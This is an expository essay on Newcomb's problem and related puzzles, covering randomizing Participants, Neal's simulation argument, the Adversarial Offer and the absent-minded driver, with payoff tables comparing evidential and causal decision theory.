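If the Predictor's forecasts were consistently right 60% of the time, Participants could rely on that record even if the Predictor had no good reason for its assumptions about freebits. But such a stable record would be evidence that freebits behave like ordinary chance, at least on average over many people.

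### Whether the fine details matter

The no-cloning theorem rules out a perfect copy of the Participant, but the Predictor only needs a copy that chooses the same number of boxes. Neal therefore asks whether thought depends only on coarse features of the brain, which a scanner could measure accurately enough without disturbing the brain much. Neal calls this an empirical question and says nobody knows the answer.

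A digital computer shows how coarse features can be enough. Its transistors depend on quantum physics, but its designers made sure that only the zeros and ones affect the result, and anybody can copy those. Aaronson calls this a clean digital abstraction layer and asks whether a brain has anything like it. If the firing of nerve cells formed such a layer, and smaller events affected it only as noise with known probabilities, a Predictor could copy the layer and simulate the noise with random numbers. Evolution had no need to make brains easy to copy, so they may lack such a layer.

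In the blog post, Aaronson argued that people can base their choice on anything they like, such as whether the number of letters in some words from a childhood memory is odd or even. He concluded that whoever can predict how many boxes a Participant takes must be able to predict everything else about that person too. One commenter replied that only a small part of the brain might need predicting, and another doubted that people can really base a decision on any aspect of their experience. Both replies are plausible. To predict a Participant who counts letters, the Predictor must know their memories, but memories probably consist of fairly stable physical changes, not fragile quantum states.

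Neal calls his opinion "somewhat, but not highly, informed". He thinks it is probably possible in principle to measure and simulate a person closely enough to create a conscious being very similar to them, although the practical difficulties are almost certainly insurmountable. For some Participants, he still expects a significant chance that this being would choose differently. This seems a reasonable guess. Most of the inaccuracy would probably come from ordinary ignorance about memories and reaction times, which the Predictor can represent by sampling. Freebits would add a problem that sampling can't solve only if they affected decisions quickly enough, in people close enough to undecided, and in a pattern that no stable probability could describe.

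## A participant who flips a coin

A Participant can also be unpredictable on purpose. Suppose one plans to roll a ten-sided die and take one box unless it lands on 9 or 10. No scan can show how the die will land, but a good enough simulation could reveal the plan, and the Predictor would then know that the probability of one-boxing is exactly 0.8. Using random numbers in the simulation is clearly right in this case, because one-boxing in 80% of runs matches the real chance in the Participant's deliberation. The Predictor still has to fill the box or leave it empty, and writers on Newcomb's problem disagree about which it should do.

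### Three rules for filling the box

Under the strictest rule, from Nozick's 1969 paper, the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the Participant to randomize consciously, for instance by flipping a coin or by taking one box only if the next thing they see is blue. A randomizer then gets $1,000 if they end up taking both boxes and nothing if they take one. Their average is $1,000 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of one-boxing that they have set, which is less than the $1,000 they would get by simply taking both boxes.

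Aaronson suggested a milder rule in the blog post on Newcomb's problem: the Predictor fills the box with probability p. There are four possible outcomes:

- The box is full and the Participant takes one box, with probability p², for $1,000,000.
- The box is full and the Participant takes both, with probability p(1 − p), for $1,001,000.
- The box is empty and the Participant takes both, with probability (1 − p)², for $1,000.
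- The box is empty and the Participant takes one box, with probability p(1 − p), for nothing.

The average payoff simplifies to

$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p)

Each extra percentage point of p adds $9,990, so the best policy is p = 1. A Predictor who could foresee the coin toss would produce the same average, because the Participant would get $1,000,000 whenever the toss led to one-boxing and $1,000 whenever it led to two-boxing. This is why Aaronson thinks flipping a coin does not avoid the problem. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) uses a similar problem with an expected reward of 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4, which also rises until p = 1.

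Under a threshold rule, the Predictor fills the box if p is above one half. The Participant then gets $1,000,000 plus an average of $1,000 × (1 − p) from the transparent box, or about $1,000,500 in total if p is just above one half. There is no best policy, because a p of 0.501 pays slightly more than 0.51, and 0.5001 pays slightly more than 0.501.

| p | Nozick's rule | Aaronson's rule | Threshold rule |
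|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.49 | $510 | $490,510 | $510 |
| 0.51 | $490 | $510,490 | $1,000,490 |
| 0.8 | $200 | $800,200 | $1,000,200 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

A Predictor would be following Aaronson's rule if it simulated the Participant once, including the die roll, and the threshold rule if it ran many simulations and predicted the majority choice.

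The Predictor can be inaccurate under both rules. At p = 0.8, it is right 68% of the time under Aaronson's rule and 80% under the threshold rule. These are the same accuracies it had with one run and with very many runs, respectively, from a blurred scan. Close to p = 0.5, where Participants exploit the threshold rule best, it is right only about half the time under either rule. Neal mentions that counting a forecast of one-boxing as correct whenever p is at least one half would protect the Predictor's record. It would then never be wrong about anybody whose p it knew. But its record would measure how well it predicts plans, while EDT's formula for the value of one-boxing uses the probability that it predicts the choice.

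Exploiting the threshold also requires a Predictor who reads p very precisely. If its readings have a standard deviation of 0.01, it will read a p of 0.51 as below one half about 16% of the time, which costs the Participant about $159,000 on average. The Participant's best choice against this Predictor is a p of about 0.55, which pays only about $450 more than always one-boxing.

If the Participant sets p after the Predictor has filled the boxes, CDT recommends p = 0 under all three rules, since the contents are fixed and each percentage point of p costs $10. EDT recommends p = 1 under Nozick's rule and Aaronson's, so under those two rules the theories disagree as they do in the original problem. Under the threshold rule, EDT recommends randomizing.

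### Is it fair to forbid the coin?

Neal considers Nozick's rule an unmotivated restriction. Everyone would find it odd if the Predictor left the box empty for Participants who used logarithms while deliberating, and Neal thinks it similarly odd to rule out randomizing, which people commonly do in games.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because using logarithms doesn't make anybody harder to predict. Newcomb's problem requires a Predictor with some skill, but if every Participant tossed a fair coin, no Predictor could be right more than half the time. A penalty for randomizing gives Participants a reason not to toss coins.

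The online post *Newcomb's Problem dissolved?* argues that a Participant could defeat any Predictor by sending a single photon at a half-silvered mirror and taking one box or two depending on whether it passes through. One commenter replies that the Predictor can leave the box empty for anyone who deliberately makes its job difficult, which makes the problem exactly as hard as before. Another points out that the problem needs only some people who are predictable when they face the boxes, not a Predictor who can foresee anything anyone might do. The post's author accepts that the Predictor could impose such a penalty, and would one-box anyway because an extra $1,000 isn't worth the risk.

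The Predictor could enforce the penalty without special powers. Discussing a similar problem in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out that even if nobody can predict how a coin will land, the decision to flip one should be as predictable as any other decision.

A better objection to Nozick's rule is that it penalizes the wrong people. A Predictor who knows what is in the room might well foresee the next blue object a Participant will see, so it doesn't need to punish that Participant. The rule also doesn't apply to someone whose choice depends on a chance event in the brain that they know nothing about, although they may be just as unpredictable as a coin-flipper. The Predictor could instead leave the box empty for anyone it can't predict confidently, but it would then also punish people whose minds are made up but whose scans are blurred.

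In the standard problem, the usual arguments favor taking either one box or both, and Neal adds that even an indifferent Participant could pick arbitrarily. A ban therefore changes the best policy only if the Predictor would otherwise use something like the threshold rule.

### The same 0.8 in two different problems

Neal's population of randomizers, half with a one-boxing probability of 0.8 and half with 0.2, shows why it matters whether Participants know their own probabilities. The Predictor fills the box for everyone in the first group and for no one in the second. Among 1,000 Participants, the results would typically be:

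| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First group (box full) | 400 | 100 |
| Second group (box empty) | 100 | 400 |

Suppose first that the 0.8 and 0.2 express the Predictor's ignorance. Its scan can sort people into two types but can't show what any individual will do, and Participants don't know their own type. Of the 500 who take one box, 400 find the million. Of the 500 who take both, 100 do. A Participant's choice is therefore evidence about their type and so about the forecast, and EDT values the two acts at

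0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000 for one box, and

0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000 for both.

Participants who instead use a die to set the probability at 0.8 deliberately already know that the box is full, so the die's result gives them no further evidence about it. For them, two-boxing is better by $1,000 under both EDT and CDT, although an outside observer would see the same table of results.

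Neal's formal conditions make the difference exact. Write C for the event that the forecast is correct and B for everything the Participant knows. Condition (k), which Neal requires of a standard Newcomb problem, is

Pr(C | one box, B) = Pr(C | both boxes, B) = R

Participants who don't know their type satisfy condition (k) with R = 0.8. For someone who has set p = 0.8 and knows it, the forecast is correct with probability 1 if the die selects one box and probability 0 if it selects two. Condition (k) therefore fails for this participant, even though the Predictor is right about 80% of all one-boxers and 80% of all two-boxers.

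For problems with unpredictable randomizing, Neal therefore considers a weaker condition, (k′):

Pr(C | B) = R

This requires the right accuracy only before the Participant knows how the die has landed. The person who set 0.8 meets this requirement, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

| Who is judging | Forecast correct, given one box | Forecast correct, given both boxes | Forecast correct, before the choice |
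|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Participant who doesn't know their type | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Participant who has set p = 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Participant who has set p = 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

EDT's usual argument for one-boxing uses the two middle columns, so it needs (k). If a problem satisfies only (k′), an evidential decision theorist can have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, even when the Predictor has an excellent record.

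The Participant's decision depends on whether they know the probability, regardless of whether it comes from ignorance or chance. If the first group's 0.8 came from chance events in their brains that they had never noticed, their choices would still be evidence about their type, and EDT would still value the acts at $800,000 and $201,000. Conversely, a Participant whose mind was settled but who had seen the Predictor's scan result would be in the same position as the one with the die.

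They would have to be very sure, though, because EDT recommends taking both boxes only when a Participant is more than about 99.97% confident of belonging to the first group. At 90% confidence, taking one box would raise the probability that the box is full to 97%, and taking both would lower it to 69%, so EDT still recommends one box by a wide margin. A Participant might be sure enough of their p if they have written down a rule for a ten-sided die, but not if they merely feel that they usually lean toward one box.

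The die also moves the disagreement between EDT and CDT to an earlier decision, the choice of p. EDT favors setting p at 0.8, because doing so shows that the box is full and is worth $1,000,200 on average, compared with $800 for setting p at 0.2. But once the Participant has set p at 0.8, EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the roll. Someone who will do this hasn't set p at 0.8, and a Predictor who foresees it will leave the box empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the same kind of conflict in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An evidential decision theorist would pay to commit to taking only one box before looking at them, but would take both after looking.

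### Escaping Death with a coin

Randomizing helps much more against a Predictor who benefits from being right. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. Death has already written down which city to visit, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man will be.

If the prediction is infallible, the man will die wherever he goes. Solomon notes in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that EDT is therefore indifferent between the cities, which seems sensible. CDT has more trouble, because once the man settles on a city, he has reason to think the other would be safer.

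If Death is right about 99% of ordinary decisions but can't predict a coin flip, using a coin raises the man's chance of survival from 1% to 50%, so EDT recommends using it.

CDT's calculation leaves out this advantage. Suppose the man thinks Death is in Damascus with probability d. Under CDT, his chance of survival is d if he goes to Aleppo, 1 − d if he stays, and one half if he tosses the coin. Either d or 1 − d is always at least one half, so the coin is never strictly better than the better city. He is indifferent between the coin and the better city only when d is one half.

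The problem therefore stays as hard as it was only if Death can predict the coin or punishes people who use one, perhaps by sending someone to each city.

### The Frustrater

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue against CDT using a case in which the agent may not randomize. The agent can take box A, box B, or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the boxes. If it predicted that the agent would take one of the boxes, it put all $100 in the other. If it predicted the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

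Spencer and Wells think taking the envelope is clearly rational, since anyone who takes a box will probably find it empty. But CDT never recommends the envelope. Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, the expected contents of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more.

Without a ban on randomizing, the envelope wouldn't be the best choice either. An agent who chooses between the boxes by flipping an unpredictable coin gets $50 on average, whatever the Frustrater predicted. Spencer and Wells therefore assume in a footnote that the agent can't randomize, or that the Frustrater is good at detecting randomization and punishes it severely.

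Any example of this kind needs such an assumption. CDT rejects the envelope whatever the agent believes because the two boxes are worth $50 on average in every case, which is also what the coin pays. John von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to all problems with finitely many options and forecasts. If CDT rejects a safe option whatever the agent believes about the forecast, then some way of randomizing among the other options does better on average than the safe one, whatever the forecast was.

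Spencer and Wells also give an everyday example that needs no ban. A commuter can take a ferry or either of two highways. On any given day, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower. The commuter expects others to reason the same way, so whichever highway looks better will probably be the slow one. Suppose the ferry takes 60 minutes and the highways take 55 and 120. Choosing a highway by coin would take 87.5 minutes on average, longer than the ferry. But the example is also less of a problem for CDT, which recommends the ferry unless the commuter is more than about 92% sure which highway is faster.

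Another of their examples includes something like a coin. The agent presses one of two buttons, with either hand, and receives the contents of the matching box. One box holds $100 and the other nothing. A predictor called the Semi-Frustrater has put the $100 in the box it expects the agent not to choose, but it has scanned only half of the agent's brain. It is right 90% of the time about people who press with the right hand and 50% of the time about people who press with the left. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5.

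CDT recommends the right hand, because for either button it pays $5 more than the left. EDT values a right-handed press at 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15 and a left-handed press at $50. Spencer and Wells agree with EDT here, and conclude that it can be rational to choose a causally dominated option. Using the left hand amounts to paying $5 for a coin toss that the predictor can't foresee. An agent with a real coin could toss it to pick the button, press with the right hand, and get $55 on average. So the case against dominance also depends on the agent not having a coin.

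Solomon argues that the Frustrater poses no problem for CDT that earlier examples didn't already pose. The coin calculation fits this view, since Death in Damascus also becomes much easier for anyone who can randomize.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a way to take money from people who follow CDT. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. She and the buyer both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

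Whichever box the buyer buys, it contains $3 only if the seller was wrong, so the average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of 25 cents. EDT recommends buying nothing. CDT recommends buying a box, by the following argument:

1. At most one of the boxes is empty, so the buyer's probabilities that each box contains money add up to at least 1.
2. At least one of those probabilities is therefore one half or more.
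3. By CDT's reckoning, that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1, a profit of 50 cents.

The seller could still make money if she were right only 55% of the time instead of 75%, by using $2.10 in place of the $3. According to CDT, buying would still have an expected profit of at least 5 cents, but the buyer would lose 5.5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the scheme so that the buyer is certain to lose money. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A buyer who knows that they will follow CDT on Tuesday expects the sale to lose them 25 cents, so they pay the 20 cents to cancel it. They could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

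All of this assumes that the buyer has no coin that is unpredictable to the seller. With such a coin, the buyer could choose a box at random and make at least 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that CDT doesn't require the buyer to do so. A buyer who follows CDT never strictly prefers the coin, so a buyer could settle ties alphabetically, still be following CDT, and lose money. And if one box always contained an extra cent, the buyer might not be indifferent between the boxes.

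This leaves buyers who do randomize whenever they are indifferent. The seller can defeat her own scheme if she deals with them in the obvious way, which is to adopt a ban like Nozick's and leave both boxes empty if she predicts a coin toss. A buyer who expects her to predict a coin toss will think both boxes are probably empty, and CDT then recommends buying nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let the seller watch the buyer choose and remove the money if she sees a coin. Tossing the coin now causes a loss, so CDT rules it out, and the buyer is back in the original problem. They think detecting a coin toss is no less realistic than predicting a choice. That seems right, but this seller can change what is in the boxes after the buyer starts to choose, which Newcomb's Predictor can't do. They also sketch a more complicated version in which the seller doesn't watch the buyer, but increases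 the prizes to make up for the buyer's suspicion that both boxes are empty.

Some defenders of CDT say that an agent should always be able to randomize unpredictably. They also require that a choice still look best to someone who knows they will make it. In the Adversarial Offer, none of the three simple options passes this test, but buying each box with probability one half does. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* objects that a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems it applies to. It would be strange for the theory to work only because agents without access to independent randomness happen to be rare or unimportant.

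Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a deterministic program whose code the seller has read, so it has no coin that the seller can't predict. They find it unsatisfactory to say that such a program can't follow CDT. As a possible repair, they suggest letting the buyer hold a range of probabilities and judge each purchase by its worst case. This version of CDT declines the Adversarial Offer and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

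A ban on randomizing is reasonable when the question is how a theory treats predictable agents. But examples that depend on such a ban don't show that CDT loses money for someone who has a good coin and is willing to use it.

### A coin that isn't really unpredictable

A Participant may also be wrong to think the Predictor can't foresee their coin toss. Neal points out that a Predictor might simulate the room accurately enough to do so. A Participant who sets p = 0.51 against what they think is a threshold Predictor expects $1,000,490. If the Predictor instead foresees each toss and fills the box accordingly, they get only $510,490 on average.

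The mistake is worse when an agent can repeat it. In a game that decision theorists have discussed online, a player says either "zero" or "one" in each round, or leaves the game. The player loses 1 point if a Predictor has forecast the answer correctly and gains 3 points if it hasn't. A player who chooses by flipping a coin they believe is unpredictable expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point per round. If the Predictor can foresee the coin, the player loses a point every round. After 100 rounds they have lost 100 points when they expected to gain 100, and they will keep playing if their beliefs about the coin never change.

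A player who can learn will stop fairly soon. Suppose they start with a 1% suspicion that the Predictor can always foresee the coin. Seven losses in a row have a 1 in 128 chance if the coin is unpredictable, but are certain if the Predictor can foresee it. After the seventh loss, the suspicion has risen to 56%, the next round has a negative expected value, and the player should leave. A player who started with no suspicion would never leave, because Bayes's rule can't raise a probability of zero.

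Commenters on the game point out that an orthodox causal decision theorist can lose in the same way without a coin. If this player thinks the Predictor has probably forecast "zero," they say "one" and expect to win, because they treat the forecast as independent of their answer. Learning about the coin wouldn't help them. They could know that the Predictor has been right in every round so far and still expect to gain at least a point on average from the next one.

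## Several simulations of a participant who randomises

Suppose the Predictor can't read the probability a randomizing Participant has set, so it simulates the Participant several times, coin tosses included, and predicts the majority choice. The best probability then depends on how many simulations the Predictor runs. It also depends on the possibility that the Participant is one of the simulations, which they have had no reason to consider so far.

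### You may be the simulation

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that if the Predictor works by simulating the Participant's thoughts, a good enough simulation would be conscious on a functionalist view. On that view, having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The simulation would have the Participant's thoughts and believe it was standing in front of two boxes. Anyone facing the boxes therefore can't tell whether they are the real Participant or the simulated one. If they are simulated, their choice has an ordinary causal effect on the opaque box, because the Predictor fills it according to what the simulation does.

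Aaronson independently published the same idea in his 2005 blog post. He defines "you" as "anything that suffices to predict your future behavior", so a perfect simulation of you is you. Pinching yourself doesn't show whether you are in the simulation, since the simulation pinches itself too.

With one simulation, the Participant has an even chance of being real or simulated. Taking only the opaque box costs the real Participant $1,000, but if the simulated one does it, the real one gains $1,000,000. Neal calculates the advantage of one-boxing under CDT as

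½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

This figure doesn't depend on the Predictor's accuracy or on what the other copy does. EDT also recommends one box in this version of the problem, by $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, that is nearly twice the first figure, because EDT includes the other copy's likely choice.

The argument depends on functionalism, or something like it. If simulations aren't conscious, a conscious Participant knows they aren't being simulated, and CDT goes back to recommending both boxes. But the Participant doesn't need much confidence in functionalism for CDT to recommend one box, since one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of being simulated is above about 1 in 1,000. A Participant who thinks functionalism has a 1% chance of being true, and who would then have an even chance of being simulated, should still take one box, because its expected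 payoff is about $4,000 higher.

The simulated Participant must also care about the real one's money, even though the Predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the simulated Participant chooses. A Participant who didn't care would assume they were real, since their choice would otherwise make no difference to them. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulated Participant has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and can never rule out being the real one. He adds in his 2006 paper that the Participant may have planned to give the money to charity all along.

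One might object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the Participant can't be sure that the Predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal accepts that one could see it this way, but says this would make Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect Predictor impossible.

### Three simulations and eight cents

In his 2026 paper, Neal goes on to a Predictor who runs three simulations and forecasts whatever the majority do. The Participant knows this. All four copies, one real and three simulated, take one box with the same probability p, and their coins land independently. If q is the probability that at least two simulated copies take one box (3p² − 2p³, as before), the real Participant receives on average

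u = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p)

Always taking one box gives $1,000,000. If each copy instead takes both boxes one time in 10,000, the real Participant gains an average of 10 cents from the transparent box. The opaque box is empty only if two simulated copies take both boxes in the same trial. This happens in about 3 in 100 million trials and costs 3 cents on average. The plan therefore earns an average of 7 cents more than always taking one box.

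The best p is where a small change in it no longer alters the average payoff:

6,000,000 × p(1 − p) = 1,000

The average payoff is highest at p = 0.99983, where it is $1,000,000.08. Neal concedes that a gain of eight cents may seem underwhelming, but it is enough to show that randomizing can help. With only one simulation there would be no gain, because q would equal p and the participant would lose the full million whenever the simulation happened to take both boxes.

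### The same answer from inside

The calculation so far takes the view of an outside observer. A copy who is actually choosing has a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being simulated. If it is simulated, its choice changes the forecast only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = −$250 + $1,500,000 × p(1 − p)

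This is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, which gives p = 0.99983 again. At that value, no copy has reason to regret how its coin lands. The value is also stable, since taking both boxes would look better at a slightly higher p and taking one box would look better at a slightly lower p. EDT and CDT give the same result here because Neal assumes that a copy learns about the others from the p it has set, not from how its own coin lands.

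The formula has another consequence, which Neal doesn't mention. At p = 0 it gives −$250, because no single simulated copy could change the majority. Under CDT, a copy who expects all the others to take both boxes should therefore do the same, and the real Participant would leave with $1,000. This problem can't arise with a single simulation, because its choice always decides the forecast. With three simulations it hardly matters, since it arises only if copies expect p to be below 0.00017.

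### More simulations

For any odd number of simulations, n, the best p satisfies

n × C × (p(1 − p))^((n − 1)/2) = 0.001

where C is the number of ways the other n − 1 simulations can split evenly. The table shows how quickly the result changes:

| Simulations | Best p | Average gain over always taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 0.99983 | $0.08 |
| 11 | 0.946 | $45 |
| 101 | 0.703 | $287 |
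| 1,001 | 0.571 | $426 |

More simulations help a Participant who randomises because they give the Predictor a better estimate of p. At p = 0.703, a majority of three simulations would take both boxes 21% of the time, losing the Participant the million, but a majority of 101 would do so only about once in 100,000 trials. With 101 simulations, the Participant can therefore take the extra $1,000 fairly often with little danger of losing the million. As the number of simulations grows, the best p approaches one half and the gain approaches $500, as under the threshold rule.

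For a fixed p above one half, extra simulations make the Predictor more accurate. But Participants who know about them will lower p, and the Predictor's accuracy is then almost equal to p. The Predictor is right about the best randomizers 99.98% of the time with three simulations and only 70% with 101.

The thought that you may be a simulation also gives a causal decision theorist a much less secure reason to take one box when there are 101 simulations than when there is one. With 101, CDT recommends one box only to a copy who expects the others to take one box with a probability between 0.297 and 0.703. Below that range, a single simulated choice is too unlikely to matter. If all the copies start by expecting a p of 0.25, each will prefer both boxes, and they will end up with $1,000. An evidential decision theorist avoids this by treating their own p as evidence of the p the others have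 set.

### What the gain depends on

The Participant has to know how many simulations there are. Someone who sets p = 0.703 for 101 simulations when there are really three will get about $788,000 on average.

The copies also have to use the same p. Neal points out that being unsure of the others' p makes no difference if the uncertainty is symmetrical around one's own. This is right if the copies' deviations are independent, but a faulty simulation could shift them all in the same direction. If the real Participant sets p = 0.703 but a fault makes the 101 simulated copies take one box only 60% of the time, a majority of them will take both boxes in about 2% of trials. This costs the Participant about $20,000 on average, far more than the $287 they hoped to gain.

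Finally, the simulated coins must land independently of each other. If the simulations reproduce the real coin toss, they all make the same choice. The average payoff is then the same as under Aaronson's rule, which is highest at p = 1, so randomising gains nothing. The same is true if the simulations share a coin unrelated to the real one, because they still all make the same choice. If the coins are shared, a Participant who sets p = 0.703 gets about $297,000 less on average than one who sets p = 1, so they should choose 0.703 only if they are more than 99.9% sure that the coins are independent.

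Neal thinks the gain refutes the idea that the real and simulated Participants are the same person and must always make the same choice. The gain does show that copies can benefit from choosing differently. But Aaronson had a perfect simulation in mind, and if the simulation includes the coin, the copies will make the same choice.

### The absent-minded driver

Economists had studied a similar problem without a Predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who is planning the trip home from a bar. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both can only stay at a motel, worth 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart and won't remember having passed one.

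A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between these plans can't help, because the average lies between 0 and 1. Tossing a fresh coin at each exit can help, since the driver may then continue once and exit once. If the driver continues with probability p, the average payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p)

A fair coin gives 1.25. The best p is 2/3, which gives 4/3.

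Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomizing at the moment of choice can beat every definite plan only if the agent can face the same decision more than once in a single run of events without being able to tell. Neal's copies are in this position. Copies who share one coin are like the driver who tosses in the bar, and copies with independent coins are like the driver who tosses at each exit. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes how problems of this kind are generally equivalent to finding the highest value of a polynomial, an expression built from powers of the probabilities. The polynomial contains p² for the driver and p³ for Neal's copies.

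The dispute about the driver concerns what happens at an exit. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, and so should think there is a 3/5 chance that the exit they are at is the first. If the driver now assumes that any new probability of continuing will apply at both exits, the best probability is 1/3 instead of 2/3. The driver therefore wants to abandon the plan, even though they always knew they would reach an exit.

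Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit controls only the action there and must treat the action at the other as given. If the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, and continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The driver is therefore indifferent and can stick to the plan, as Neal's copies can at their best p.

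Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that this is a plausible assumption but not the only one. Someone who changes their mind at one exit might reasonably expect to do the same in identical circumstances later. On that view, the only consistent plan is to exit with probability 5/9. This plan seems poor, since it averages only 1.19 instead of 1.33.

This dispute does not arise in Neal's case. The driver can reach the second exit only by continuing at the first, so being asked to choose is evidence about an earlier coin. All four of Neal's copies face the boxes however the coins land, so a copy learns nothing about the others' coins from being asked. If it assumes that a new p will apply to everyone, it should still expect the real Participant to receive u on average, and the best p is still 0.99983.

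The probabilities are also less open to dispute with three simulations, because there are always four copies and the obvious probability of being the real one is 1/4. In the driver's case, the number of times the agent is asked depends on chance. Piccione and Rubinstein mention another reasonable rule, which gives the driver a 2/3 chance of being at the first exit instead of 3/5, and the driver would then prefer to continue. Philosophers disagree in a similar way about Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the earlier waking. Neal argues that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, while others say 1/2.

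Both problems do allow bad choices that are self-consistent. *Imperfect-Recall Games*, a 2024 paper on games with this kind of forgetting, explains why. Under CDT, a player's change of action at one point doesn't cause a change at other points that look the same. The player may therefore compare outcomes that no plan could produce, such as one copy taking both boxes while its identical copies take one. An online post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* points out that a choice can pass Aumann and colleagues' test without being the best plan. It suggests that the driver could work out the best plan at each exit and carry it out. Neal's copies could avoid bad choices in the same way.

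The Participant would do better than with independent coins if exactly one of the four copies always took both boxes and each copy was equally likely to be the real one. A majority of the simulations would then take one box whichever copy was real, and the real Participant would average $1,000,250. But copies who can't tell themselves apart have no way to decide which of them should take both.

### Participants who don't toss coins

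Neal adds random numbers to represent the Predictor's ignorance, but his best value of p applies only to Participants who randomize on purpose. He leaves open what a Participant should do if the copies differ for another reason, such as distraction.

The arithmetic is the same for an outside observer. Suppose 1,000 Participants have blurred scans that each leave a 0.703 probability of one-boxing, and the Predictor runs 101 simulations of each Participant. About 703 will take one box and 297 will take both, and nearly all will find the million. They again average $1,000,287. But the 0.703 is now a fact about the scan. The Participants don't know it and can't adjust it, so the calculation doesn't give them a best p to choose.

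The calculation from the Participant's point of view is more useful. If the Predictor draws each simulation's starting state from a good posterior, the real Participant is exchangeable with the simulated ones. With three simulations, a Participant should still assign a 3/4 chance to being simulated, even though the copies' memories differ in details that the scan missed.

Suppose that distraction makes 1% of copies take both boxes, independently of each other, and that the undistracted copies all take one. For an undistracted copy, CDT puts the advantage of one-boxing at

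−$250 + $1,500,000 × 0.99 × 0.01 = $14,600

The undistracted copies should take one box without tossing coins, because distraction already causes far more two-boxing than the best p would. With 101 simulations, however, 1% is much less than the best rate of about 30%, so the copies would gain by tossing coins as well.

A Participant can also get the benefit of a coin without using one. Neal gives the example of choosing by whether the digits of one's phone number add up to an even number, which few people know without working it out. If the scanner can read the Participant's memory of the number, every simulated copy has the same number and makes the same choice, so the Participant gains nothing. If the scanner can't read it, the Predictor has to draw a number for each simulation, and the copies' numbers will differ. With three simulations, planning to take both boxes only if the number ends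 in 0000 would then be worth about seven cents more than always taking one box, if the Predictor draws every ending with equal probability.

The real Participant's phone number isn't random, and nothing random needs to happen in their brain. Like the hidden card in Bellman and Blackwell's poker game, the number can replace a coin toss because the Predictor doesn't know it. But this works only because the Participant has deliberately based the choice on something the Predictor doesn't know. Someone who simply thinks the problem over and decides has no such plan, and Neal's best p gives them no reason to adopt one unless they know which details the scanner misses and how the Predictor fills them in.

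## A participant who keeps changing their mind

Participants can also end up choosing at random without planning to, if every decision they reach gives them a reason to reverse it. Neal finds this pattern in a two-stage problem called Newcomb insurance. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised the problem in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which defends EDT, according to a review by Weirich (2015). Causal decision theorists often tell one-boxers that they could have done better by taking both boxes, and Ahmed wanted to show that the same complaint applies to people who follow CDT.

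### A bet on the forecast

In the first stage, the Participant takes one box or two. The opaque box holds $100 if the Predictor predicted one-boxing and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. In Ahmed's version, the transparent box is empty.

In the second stage, before anyone opens the opaque box, the Participant must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Both bets are fair if the Predictor is right 75% of the time. The problem assumes the Predictor is right more often than that, so betting that the forecast was right looks better.

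| Strategy | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet the forecast was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet the forecast was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet the forecast was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

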